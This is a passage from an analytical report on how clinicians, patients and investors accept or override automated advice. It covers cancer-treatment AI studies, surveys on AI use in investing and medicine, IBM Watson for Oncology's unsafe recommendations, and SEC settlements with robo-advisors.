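A choice between finished plans also leaves out partial overrides, in which staff keep a machine's plan but edit it. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brachytherapy* describes software by Nicolae and colleagues that plans where to implant radioactive seeds in the prostate. Among 41 patients, about the same share of machine and human plans needed minor or major changes. The software took a little over 2 minutes per plan, while the manual method took 43. If an edit takes five minutes, staff can correct every machine plan and still save most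 of that time, so the software would still be useful even with a high rate of partial overrides.

### Chemotherapy doses from one patient's own results

CURATE.AI, a dose recommender from the National University of Singapore, uses no data from other patients. It relates the doses a patient has already received to the patient's response, for example the level of a tumour marker (a substance in the blood that tends to rise as the cancer grows). *Artificial intelligence applications in oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy for colon cancer*, a review, explains that the software describes this relationship with a quadratic curve:

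response = a + b × dose + c × dose²

Results from three different doses are enough to determine a, b and c. Suppose a patient's marker falls by 10% after a cycle at 60% of the standard dose, by 22% at 80% and by 18% at the full dose. The curve through these points is lowest at 85% of the standard dose, so the software would recommend that dose. It redraws the curve as new results arrive.

With so few points, one unusual blood test can change the advice considerably. If the marker had fallen by 24% instead of 18% at the full dose, the best dose on the curve would have been 94%. A clinician who knew that an infection or a missed tablet had affected a result would have good reason to question the recommendation.

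The researchers tested CURATE.AI in patients with advanced solid tumours whose treatment aimed to relieve symptoms, not to cure. All were due to take capecitabine, a chemotherapy tablet, alone or with other drugs. The protocol, *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)*, limits the software's inputs to each patient's own marker levels and drug doses. The inputs don't include side effects, so the clinician had to decide whether the patient could tolerate the proposed dose.

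Clinical Research News' *AI Platform Could Aid Precision Dosing for Multiple Conditions* (2025) reports that the trial enrolled 10 patients and involved three designated clinician-investigators. NUS Medicine's *Right patient, right dose, right time* reports that clinicians accepted 97.2% of the recommended doses between August 2020 and September 2022, and that some patients received doses about 20% lower on average. That acceptance rate would fit one refusal in 36 doses or two in 72.

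This is the highest acceptance rate in any of the cancer studies described here, but it is weak evidence of how other oncologists would respond. Clinicians helping to test a dosing system have a reason to follow it that their colleagues lack. The rate also depends on how much the software is allowed to change the dose. If clinicians first limit it to a narrow safe range, they will rarely find a recommendation unacceptable. Decisions about repeated doses for the same 10 patients are also not independent, since a clinician who is comfortable with one patient's third dose will probably accept a similar fourth.

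The lower doses are promising because they could mean fewer side effects. But the trial had no comparison group, and oncologists often reduce capecitabine without software when patients tolerate it badly. In the protocol, the data on efficacy and toxicity are described as exploratory and are meant to help plan a randomised trial. Such a trial would also have to check whether doses that lower a tumour marker help patients live longer or feel better.

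### Predictions that prompt a conversation

The largest randomised trial in this group tested software that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die within 180 days and prompts clinicians to consider a serious-illness conversation with them. In that conversation, the clinician asks what the patient understands about the illness and what matters most to them. The software does not recommend any treatment, so the clinician and the patient decide about treatment as they otherwise would.

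*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes how the prompts worked at nine oncology clinics of the University of Pennsylvania. Each week, clinicians received an email showing how their number of conversations compared with their colleagues' numbers. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week. These were the patients with the highest predicted risk of death, excluding anyone below 10%. Clinicians who had not opted out also received a text reminder on the morning of each listed patient's appointment.

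All the clinics began without the prompts, and the researchers randomly chose the order in which clinics received them. This stepped-wedge design lets every clinic take part, but most of the data without prompts come from the early weeks and most of the data with prompts come from later ones. Researchers therefore have to adjust for anything else that changed over time.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 20,506 patients after 40 weeks. In the table, "high-risk" means a predicted risk of at least 10%.

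| | Without prompts | With prompts | Adjusted odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation recorded, high-risk encounters | 3.4% | 13.5% | 2.62 |
| Conversation recorded, other encounters | 0.9% | 3.0% | 2.07 |
| Systemic treatment in last 14 days, all who died | 10.4% | 7.5% | 0.25 |
| Systemic treatment in last 14 days, high-risk patients who died | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.37 (p = 0.06) |

The rise from 3.4% to 13.5% probably overstates the effect of the prompts. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 4.5, but adjusting for the clinic and the period reduces it to 2.62. With a starting rate of 3.4%, an odds ratio of 2.62 means an increase to about 8.4%. The difference suggests that conversations would have become more common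 even without the prompts, or that clinics with more conversations contributed more data to the later weeks.

These percentages are shares of encounters, so a patient who has one recorded conversation in four counted visits contributes a rate of 25%, even though the prompt eventually succeeded. The other 86.5% of high-risk encounters were not necessarily overrides, because a clinician might have had the conversation without using the template that the researchers looked for, or might have planned it for the next visit. Most patients who died still had no recorded conversation, although the share who had one rose from 19.5% to 31.4%.

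Ignoring a prompt could also be sensible. Of the 2,261 patients the software classed as high-risk, 35% had died by the end of follow-up. A clinician who knew that a patient was responding well to a new drug might have been right to wait, although these conversations can also help people who live for years.

It is unclear how much the predictions contributed. Conversations also increased at encounters the software had not flagged, and the adjusted effect there was nearly as large. The weekly comparison with colleagues covered all patients, so it may have caused much of the change.

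A later trial with 4,450 patients tested what to add to the predictions, so it doesn't show the effect of the predictions themselves. Its control group also received messages identifying high-risk patients, according to *Proceedings of the 16th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2024). *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* reports a marginal improvement when clinicians also received comparisons with their peers and patients filled in a preparatory questionnaire. To measure the effect of the predictions, researchers would have to send some clinicians the same emails and reminders but choose the patients in another way, for example by cancer stage.

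### Less treatment near the end of life

The fall in systemic treatment (chemotherapy or immunotherapy drugs called checkpoint inhibitors) suggests that the prompts affected care as well as record-keeping. Treatment in the last two weeks of life can cause side effects with little time left for any benefit. But the evidence for this fall is weaker than the evidence on conversations. Among patients who died, 24 of 231 (10.4%) in the group without prompts had received such treatment, compared with 72 of 957 (7.5%) in the group with prompts. Without adjustment, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, so the finding depends heavily on the statistical model.

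The model's results are also puzzling, because the overall effect is stronger than the effect in either group, when it would normally lie between the two. The adjusted odds ratio is 0.25 for all the patients who died, 0.37 for the high-risk patients and 0.84 for the rest.

Most of the raw decrease came from patients the software had not flagged. Subtracting the high-risk patients from the total leaves 9 of 50 (18%) without prompts and 22 of 261 (8%) with them. The paper's table gives larger denominators for this group, 70 and 347, which are inconsistent with its other figures. If the prompts reduced late treatment by starting conversations about the right patients, the decrease should have been clearest among those the software flagged, but in that group it was about one percentage point and not statistically significant.

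Follow-up ended on 20 April 2020, so its last weeks also overlapped with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. By then, all the clinics were receiving the prompts. Manz and colleagues found no significant change in hospital deaths, intensive care admissions or hospice use. They did not measure patients' mood or quality of life in this trial.

### Tools released or piloted in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems use language models to help tumour boards or answer clinicians' questions, and some now run in software that hospitals use every day. In December 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (2025) announced a pilot of TrustedMDT, which works inside Microsoft Teams. One component summarises the patient's records, a second determines the cancer's stage, and a third drafts a treatment plan. Tumour board members can add information and question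 the reasons for a recommendation.

The approved pilot study of TrustedMDT does not let the system influence anyone's treatment. Its first phase compares the system's output with experts' decisions on anonymous past cases. In the second, clinicians from Oxford University Hospitals use it in simulated meetings. In November 2025, Soltan, Patel and Sharma published the protocol in *The TrustedMDT multi-agent ai copilot for tumour boards*, but no results have followed. The university says the system will need further studies before it is safe enough for clinical practice.

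The Princess Margaret results are a reason not to rely too much on the simulated meetings. If clinicians accept most of TrustedMDT's drafts when no patient's treatment depends on them, they may accept fewer, or more, in a real meeting. The university's announcement cites a finding that British boards often have less than two minutes to discuss each patient, which leaves little time to check a plausible draft. A simulation that allowed more time would not reveal that problem.

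*Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) describes another system, for breast cancer boards, that works from a transcript of the meeting. A prompt in the paper instructs a language model to extract the board's reasoning, reconstruct the proposed treatment as discussed, and check it against guidance from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England. This task is closer to taking minutes and auditing them than to recommending a treatment. The model would be expected to agree with the board, because the transcript contains the board's decision. A more useful test would measure how often the model flags decisions that depart from the guidance, and whether the board then changes its mind.

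The US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) is an alliance of cancer centres whose treatment guidelines oncologists use worldwide. On 1 December 2026, it released an AI chat tool straight into general use, as part of the searchable online version of the guidelines. According to NCCN (2026), the tool answers only from the guidelines and links each answer to the relevant passage. All users get two free sessions a month, and clinicians registered in the United States get more. NCCN also released software that lets other companies' AI products draw on its guidelines.

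Restricting the tool to one trusted source should reduce invented treatments and outdated advice from elsewhere on the internet, but the tool could still choose a passage that doesn't fit the patient. For example, it could accurately quote the guideline for stage II disease when the patient has stage III. A clinician who follows the link may notice the difference, but Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment showed that a supporting citation can persuade physicians to accept a wrong answer. NCCN's announcement includes no figures on the tool's accuracy or on how clinicians use it.

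### Survival, side effects and harmful overrides

None of these studies has shown that a treatment recommender helps cancer patients live longer or suffer fewer side effects. The two Princess Margaret studies mainly compared acceptability, oncologists' choices, doses and planning time. Tsang and colleagues say they could not determine whether the lower dose to the brain affected tumour control or side effects. Manz and colleagues used the deaths they recorded to study end-of-life care, not to test whether the prompts changed survival.

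A few radiotherapy studies have followed patients for longer. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways*, a systematic review, describes a trial of machine planning for prostate implants. The radiation dose, which is not a measure of health, was no worse than with manual planning, both at implantation and 30 days later.

*Recent trends of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* lists a study of head and neck cancer by Sher and colleagues that measured a clinical outcome. Their software identified lymph nodes that probably contained cancer, and patients received no preventive radiotherapy to the neck regions that seemed healthy. Within two years, no patient had a recurrence confined to those untreated regions. This result is encouraging, but the study tested the whole strategy of treating less tissue, so it does not show how much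 the software added to the oncologists' own reading of the scans.

Small studies cannot reliably detect modest differences in complication rates. If machine planning reduced the rate of a serious complication from 10% to 7%, researchers would need about 1,350 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each phase of the prostate study had 50 patients.

These studies did not count harmful overrides either, though radiotherapy researchers could try to. In the brain study, oncologists rejected the machine plan and chose a human plan for 39 patients. The hospital could ask outside experts to compare the doses in each patient's two plans, without telling them which plan was delivered, and judge whether the choice exposed the patient to avoidable risk.

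## Surveys of investors, oncologists and patients

Trials and account records mostly miss investors who ask a general-purpose chatbot for advice and cancer patients who have to accept or refuse a treatment that software has proposed. Surveys reach both groups, but many respondents have never faced the situation they are asked about, and they may not do what they say they would.

### What young investors think of AI

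The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 on 24 July 2026 who owned investments or would consider buying some in the next year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, four in five had used AI for help with investing, and around two thirds did so "occasionally or regularly". The FCA did not separate occasional from regular use, so the share who used it regularly could be much smaller.

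Among young investors, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% who trusted TV and radio, 46% the press and 29% social media influencers. The comparison leaves out financial advisers, so it does not show that young investors prefer AI to professional advice.

More than a third of respondents (38%) believed it was fine to base an investment decision solely on an AI tool's output, though some of them may never have done so. 86% understood that they should check the AI's sources. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have held both views. Perhaps they regard checking sources as part of using the AI, or perhaps they agreed with each statement because it sounded reasonable by itself.

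### Why estimates of use range from 11% to 80%

The FCA also commissioned a larger survey, reported in its *AI Consumer Research*, for which the research company Yonder questioned 5,026 UK adults with a bank account in April 2026. Press articles report other UK figures from the asset manager Fidelity International (International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*), Lloyds Banking Group (ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation*) and the research company Attest (TechRadar's *Younger adults will consult AI before a financial advisor on money problems*). *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust* (Diamant, 2026) reports the US results of a survey by the bank HSBC.

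| Survey | Respondents | What counted as use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCA, July 2026 | UK, aged 18 to 40, investing or considering it | Has used AI for help with investing | 80% |
| HSBC | Affluent US investors | Uses AI for financial and investment tasks | 57% |
| Lloyds | UK adults | Used AI for financial advice in the past year | 56% |
| Fidelity | UK retail investors | Uses generative AI to support investment decisions | 23% |
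| FCA, April 2026 | UK adults with a bank account | Uses AI for at least one personal finance task | 16% |
| Attest | UK adults under 45 | Seeks financial advice from chatbots | 11% |

Age explains part of the range. In Fidelity's survey, 36% of UK investors aged 18 to 34 used AI for investment decisions, compared with 29% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5% of those over 55. Excluding everyone over 40 therefore raises the measured rate of use. But 36% is far below 80%, and the rest of the gap probably comes from how the question was worded. Someone who once asked ChatGPT what a bond is has used AI "for help with investing" but may not say it supports their investment decisions.

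Differences between survey companies are a less likely explanation, at least for the highest and lowest figures, because the FCA ran its July survey on Attest's platform.

The choice of denominator can matter just as much within a single survey. In the April data, 16% of adults used AI for a personal finance task, but around a third of those who had shopped for investments in the past year had used AI to do it. Both figures are correct, and a newspaper could report either as the share of people who take financial advice from AI.

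A sponsor can also choose which answers to compare. HSBC, which sells wealth management, found that only 7% of its US respondents called AI the most influential factor in their latest investment decision, while 59% credited financial professionals or institutions with their latest investment idea. These questions differ, since an investor can get an idea from an adviser and then decide based on an AI's analysis. It is fairer to compare answers to the same question. Among respondents with at least $2 million to invest, 67% got their latest idea from professionals or institutions and 16% from AI. Although much smaller, AI's share is substantial for a source that few investors could have used five years earlier.

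### Looking things up and acting on advice

Among respondents to the April survey who used AI for a personal finance task, 72% had it summarise, explain or simplify information and 61% had it suggest a course of action. About a quarter uploaded personal data such as bank statements, and 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software.

The FCA also reports that, after using AI to shop for investments, 78% of people compared its advice with other information, 18% followed its suggestion and 6% ignored it. Some also sought advice from people, with 13% speaking to someone at a financial firm and 11% consulting friends or family.

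Respondents could choose several answers, and someone who compared the advice with other sources and then took it may have ticked only the box for comparing. The 18% therefore does not measure reliance, and the other 82% did not all override the advice. At least 76% said neither that they had followed the suggestion nor that they had ignored it, so it is unknown how often their final choice matched the AI's.

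People were less willing to let AI act for them than advise them. Researchers described three versions of an AI saving and investing service and asked people whether they would use each one.

| What the AI does | Would definitely or probably use it |
| --- | --- |
| Suggests options and leaves the action to the customer | 34% |
| Acts, but asks permission each time | 28% |
| Acts alone within rules the customer has set | 20% |

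Everyone saw the versions in this order, and the last may have seemed riskier because people had just read about two milder ones. Showing each person only one version would have avoided this problem.

### Mistaken beliefs about protection

In the July survey, 44% of young investors believed regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and 32% thought they would get compensation from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme or the Financial Ombudsman Service if AI advice went wrong. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots. A spokeswoman for the ombudsman, quoted in LBC's *Brits using AI to help them invest 'may not be protected'*, said people who relied on AI-generated advice would not be able to complain to it.

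The 44% may include some people who were partly right, because a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably come under the FCA's rules. The April survey avoided this ambiguity by naming ChatGPT and Gemini when it asked people what they could do if something went wrong after using such a tool for investment advice.

| Answer | All adults | People who have used AI | People who use AI for personal finance |
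| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No formal route (correct) | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| At least one protection that does not exist | 21% | 24% | 41% |
| Don't know | 39% | 33% | 20% |

People who used AI for their finances were about as likely as everyone else to answer correctly, but they were much less likely to say they didn't know and twice as likely to be wrong. Using AI may make people overconfident about their rights, or people who assume they have protection may be more willing to use AI.

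Mistaken beliefs were also more common among people willing to give AI more control. Among regular AI users who trusted it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them, 51% would probably use a financial AI that acts on its own, compared with 21% of other regular users. The trusting users were also more likely to think they had a route to complain about bad AI advice (39% compared with 18%).

COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* quotes Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, as saying in October 2026 that the regulator's answer was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clearer". Better information might correct the mistaken beliefs, but people do not always act on what they know. In another survey that month, about investment promotions made with AI, the FCA found that only 38% of people under 35 would check whether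 a firm was authorised before investing, compared with 73% of those over 65.

### What oncologists said they would do when an AI disagreed

For *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, Hantel, Walsh and colleagues (2024) surveyed a random sample of US oncologists between November 2022 and July 2023. They sent paper questionnaires with a $25 gift card, and 204 oncologists replied, a response rate of 53%. Over half had no training in AI. Andrew Hantel noted in Dana-Farber's *Study provides a first look at oncologists' views on ethical implications* that cancer clinics then used AI mainly for diagnosis, so many respondents had probably never used a tool that recommends treatments.

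One question described an AI model, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, that selected a different drug regimen from the one the oncologist had planned to recommend. The most common response (36.8%) was to present both options and let the patient decide. Compared with other oncologists, those at academic hospitals had about three times the odds of switching to the AI's choice rather than keeping their own. They also had about 2.6 times the odds of leaving the decision to the patient, but that result narrowly missed the paper's threshold for significance (p = 0.02 against 0.017).

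An oncologist who presents both their own choice and the computer's leaves the final decision to the patient, so this response is neither reliance nor an override. The patient's decision may still depend on how the oncologist presents the options. A patient who hears "I would choose this one, but the computer suggests that one" will probably choose differently from a patient who sees two unlabelled treatments.

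| Statement | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Oncologists must be able to explain an AI model used for treatment decisions | 84.8% |
| Patients must be able to explain it too | 23.0% |
| Patients should consent to AI in treatment decisions | 81.4% |
| Patients should consent to AI in diagnostic decisions | 56.4% |
| Developers should be responsible for medical or legal problems | 90.7% |
| Physicians should share that responsibility | 47.1% |
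| Hospitals should share that responsibility | 43.1% |

Hantel and colleagues see a paradox in asking patients to choose between an oncologist's recommendation and an AI's without expecting them to understand the AI. The paradox is weaker if the choice depends on side effects or time in hospital, since patients can weigh those without knowing how either recommendation was made. Asking them to choose is harder to defend if the two regimens differ mainly in how likely they are to work. Patients must then judge whether the oncologist or the software is more likely to be right, and they have less basis for that judgment than the oncologist does.

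About three quarters of the oncologists (76.5%) thought they should protect patients from biased AI, but only 27.9% were confident that they could tell how representative a model's data were. According to the paper, 103 of the 156 who accepted this duty were confident, which is impossible if only 57 in the whole sample were. The 103, about two thirds of the 156, were presumably those who lacked confidence.

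### Surveys of clinicians since 2023

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 US physicians used AI in their work, twice the share in 2023. They used it mostly for documentation and summaries, and the survey covered all specialties, so the figure does not measure how many oncologists take treatment advice from AI.

Figures for decisions about cancer treatment are much lower. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* (Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Luxembourg's oncologists and oncology trainees in early 2026, and 25 of the 42 replied. All 25 had used a language model, and 21 (84%) supported AI as a decision-support tool, but only five (20%) said they used a language model for clinical decision support. Even that may be too high, because respondents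 decided for themselves what counted as decision support, and the paper reports that these five mostly used AI for documentation. In *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology*, 17.1% of respondents had used ChatGPT to prepare for a tumour board or help with clinical decisions, although 53.3% expected such tools to become standard.

In Luxembourg, 88% of respondents expected to bear the main legal responsibility for errors made with AI, while 47% of US oncologists thought physicians should share responsibility. The difference does not necessarily reflect a change in opinion, because the Luxembourg figure is about who would be held responsible rather than who should be. An oncologist could consistently believe that developers should be liable for their software's mistakes and that a court will hold the doctor liable.

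Clinicians who welcome AI advice still want to check it. In *Physicians' acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools*, Stalp, Schneider and colleagues (2026) surveyed 29 of the 38 physicians in a gynaecology department in Hannover, Germany. On a scale from 1 (no agreement) to 7 (full agreement), the median was 6 for using a language model regularly to plan treatment and 1 for adopting its recommendations without checking them. The median for general trust in such recommendations was 4, so the physicians were willing to use the software without trusting it much.

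The Hannover physicians were divided over whether patients must be told that a doctor has used such a tool, whereas most of the US oncologists wanted patients to consent. The two surveys covered different countries and used different questions, and only seven of the Hannover physicians specialised in gynaecological cancer. About two thirds of the Hannover group had attended a presentation introducing the technology, which may have made their answers more favourable.

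*The AI That's Already Here*, from the Association of Cancer Care Centers, a US professional body, reports that 80% of respondents to the association's survey were concerned that overreliance on AI would weaken clinical judgement or skills. The share was similar among respondents with and without experience of AI.

There seems to be no comparable survey of how financial advisers check AI output or how often they reject it.

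### How cancer patients would respond to AI treatment advice

In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 110 men on active surveillance for prostate cancer, which means regular tests instead of immediate treatment. They asked the men to imagine that a doctor had confirmed they could safely choose either treatment or continued surveillance, and that an AI had then recommended one of the two.

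| Response | AI recommends treatment | AI recommends surveillance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject the advice outright | 5 men | 4 men |
| Accept it without checking | None | 3 men |
| Consider it, usually after asking a doctor or doing more research | Everyone else | Everyone else |

The researchers suggest that patients may be more careful about advice to start treatment because treatment is riskier. The evidence for this is thin, since only three men accepted advice to continue surveillance, compared with none who accepted advice to start treatment, and the overall difference in responses was not statistically significant. The men had also already chosen surveillance, so accepting advice to continue meant changing nothing. As with investors who keep a robo-advisor's default portfolio, it is hard to tell whether they agreed with the advice or just stayed with what they had.

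These men may be unusually well informed, because they answered through a newsletter for patients on surveillance and the estimated response rate was 5.5%. Their median trust was 8 out of 10 for urologists and 6 for AI, but nearly all of them would at least consider the AI's advice. Similarly, the Hannover physicians wanted to use software that they only moderately trusted.

Larger surveys cover AI in treatment more generally. *Patients' Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care* (Santos Teles, Bryl and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering clinics in late 2024. Of these, 64.8% were comfortable with AI in treatment planning, 80.2% in cancer screening and 61.5% in prognosis. About half had concerns about AI in their care, most often about losing contact with doctors or about medical errors.

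*Artificial intelligence in oncology* reports a UK survey of 475 people, most of them current or former cancer patients. Only 3% completely trusted AI to make accurate and unbiased healthcare decisions, and 36% were unsure about or unwilling to accept its help with their treatment. The other 64% would accept its help, almost exactly the share of New York patients who were comfortable with it. The UK survey seems more negative at first because the paper reports the share who were unsure or unwilling rather than the share in favour.

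Patients appear more willing to accept AI as an aid to their doctor than to trust it as a source of facts. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 41.8% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to give accurate information about their response to therapy. The survey covered hospital patients in general, so differences in illness and country may explain some of the gap between these results and those of the cancer surveys.

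Many patients already consult AI without a doctor. In the prostate cancer survey, about two thirds of patients had used it for a health question at least once, and 19 of the 25 Luxembourg physicians had seen patients bring AI-generated information to an appointment. The surveys do not show how many of those patients refused or delayed treatment because of what they read.

### Comparing answers with behaviour

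Few researchers have both surveyed people about automated advice and watched them use it. In the experiment with meaningless drug-sensitivity labels, physicians' attitudes to AI did not significantly predict how much the labels influenced them.

UK consumers were reluctant to let AI act alone, but most UK participants in the ten-week investment market, a similar but different group, left the software's default trades in place. Those participants had not chosen the default version, however. People might avoid signing up for automatic trading and still rarely override it once they have it.

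The Hannover physicians insisted on checking advice, which protects patients only if checking catches errors. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who had looked at the AI's citations still sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one. A physician who sincerely rejects unverified advice can therefore still check bad advice and follow it.

The closest thing to a behavioural test of patients is an experiment with written scenarios in which researchers vary whether a fictional doctor uses AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reviews earlier work of this kind. In surveys and interviews, many patients say they would accept AI in a supporting role. In some experiments, people accepted decisions made with AI as readily as those made by a doctor alone, but in others they rated the doctor as less competent, empathetic or trustworthy after learning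 that the doctor used AI. Asking patients whether they object to AI may therefore understate how negatively they react when told that a doctor uses it.

Nobody appears to have tested whether oncologists actually present both options when an AI recommends a different treatment from theirs. Researchers could record consultations in such cases and note whether the oncologist mentioned the AI's recommendation and which treatment the patient received.

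## Documented failures, enforcement cases and responsibility for harm

Experiments and surveys can show how people respond to automated advice, but they rarely document harm from it. Evidence of harm comes mostly from leaked documents, audits and enforcement orders. The cases in these sources came to light because somebody complained, leaked a file or opened an investigation, so they can show how failures happen but can't be used to estimate their frequency.

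### How IBM trained Watson for Oncology

The agreement studies of Watson did not test whether its advice was safe. The best evidence on safety is STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). STAT's reporters saw parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, gave in June and July 2017.

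Norden mainly blamed Watson's training. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering and IBM engineers had made up "synthetic" patients, and one or two doctors for each type of cancer had taught the system what to recommend. By July 2017, IBM had trained it on eight cancers, using from 106 cases for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and had chosen these numbers without advice from statisticians. Watson therefore learned the preferences of a few specialists, which sometimes differed from the NCCN guidelines, and it was slow to take in new research.

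Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the use of invented patients. It said the developers began with historical patients in 2014, but IBM decided that invented ones were better because old records reflect old standards of care. That concern is reasonable, but a real record also shows how the patient fared, while an invented case contains only a doctor's opinion about what to do.

A small set of cases can also miss uncommon complications. Suppose 1% of patients have a complication that rules out a particular drug. Even if 106 cases were a representative sample, the chance that none included the complication would be 0.99¹⁰⁶, or about one in three. Doctors who invent cases can deliberately include rare complications, but only those they think of.

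IBM gave customers the misleading impression that Watson had learned from the records of many past patients. Its product information in February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical cases", and in 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, said Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data on past patients. An oncologist who believed this had reason to give Watson's advice more weight than it deserved.

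### What went wrong and who noticed

According to STAT, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found multiple unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson. STAT describes only one, for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, whose label warns that it can cause fatal bleeding and that patients who are already bleeding seriously should not receive it.

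Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that this recommendation came from a system test and was not for a real patient. STAT found no mention in the documents of any patient being harmed, but this does not establish that nobody was. Norden was reviewing a product and did not trace what happened to patients, and there is no published comparison of Watson's unsafe recommendations with the treatments patients received. The reporting also gives no error rate, so it is unclear whether unsafe advice appeared in one case in 20 or one in 2,000.

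Most oncologists would probably have caught the bevacizumab error because the drug's warning is prominent, but a slightly inferior drug combination would be harder to notice. Some customers had evidently stopped relying on Watson. A doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that the hospital had bought it for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases. Frequently rejecting Watson's advice would have protected patients from its errors, but it also left the hospital with little benefit from the software.

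Norden also criticised IBM's research, saying that the agreement studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He warned that a rigorous study could embarrass the company and damage its business. IBM was already selling Watson internationally, so a proper trial would have been most useful to hospitals at the time when a bad result would have harmed IBM most.

IBM replied that the account was out of date. In a statement quoted by HealthExec, it said that it had released 11 updates in a year, some of which added national guidelines, and that its oncology and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. Adding guidelines was one of the fixes Norden had proposed, so IBM may have dealt with part of the problem. But the number of patients doesn't measure whether the advice was safe.

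Kelly responded to further criticism that August, arguing that research and user feedback had repeatedly shown that Watson helped oncologists make better decisions (Healthcare Innovation, *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*, 2018). His two examples, a study that found treatable mutations in 32% of patients and a programme for nearly 3,000 veterans, both involved Watson for Genomics, a separate product that analyses tumour genes, so neither is evidence about the treatments that Watson for Oncology recommended. By then, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or reduced their Watson cancer projects, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation cited in Healthcare IT News' *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*.

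### The MD Anderson audit

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had its own project with IBM, which people often confuse with the product trained in New York. *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (The Cancer Letter, 2017) reports that the hospital spent $62.1 million on the project before abandoning it, and that University of Texas auditors found the hospital had skirted procurement rules.

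Lynda Chin, the scientist who led the project, set up agreements with IBM and the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, most of them without competitive bidding, according to an account carried by MacSurfer. Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson*, a company blog post, quotes the auditors as finding that the project also bypassed the hospital's usual IT approval process.

These findings concern contracts and money, and are not evidence that the Houston system gave dangerous advice or that it would have worked if the hospital had followed its procurement rules. Patients lost, at most, whatever else the hospital could have done with the $62 million.

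### Three robo-advisor cases

The financial cases are better documented, because the SEC could demand the firms' records. All three firms settled without admitting or denying its findings.

| Firm and fault | Period | Affected | Cost to clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schwab: did not disclose that its cash holdings would lower returns in most markets | March 2015 to November 2018 | Number not published | Not published |
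| Wealthfront: falsely claimed to monitor all accounts for wash sales | October 2012 to May 2016 | At least 31% of enrolled accounts | No dollar figure |
| Betterment: checked for losses every second day while advertising daily checks | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 clients | About $1.9 million |
| Betterment: did not disclose limits for clients who combined certain portfolios | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 accounts | About $1 million |
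| Betterment: two coding errors switched the service off | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 accounts | About $1.1 million |

Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-advisor. Instead, it moved the cash in clients' portfolios to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022) reports that cash made up 6% to 29.4% of the portfolios. Schwab's own analysis found that under most market conditions clients would earn less for the same risk.

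Schwab paid about $52 million in profits and interest, plus a $135 million penalty. The $52 million is based on what Schwab gained, so it does not measure what clients lost. Schwab declined to tell the magazine *Financial Advisor* how many clients were eligible for compensation. The closest figure is in Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, where the company wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of Americans had benefited from the service since 2015. The case was about disclosure, and Schwab planned to keep an average of about 10% in cash.

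The other two cases concern tax-loss harvesting. If a client buys a fund for $10,000 and it falls to $9,000, the software sells it and buys a similar fund, so the client stays invested but can set a $1,000 loss against taxable gains. At a 20% tax rate, that saves $200 this year. If the client buys the same or a substantially identical fund within 30 days, US tax law treats the transaction as a wash sale and the client cannot use the loss that year.

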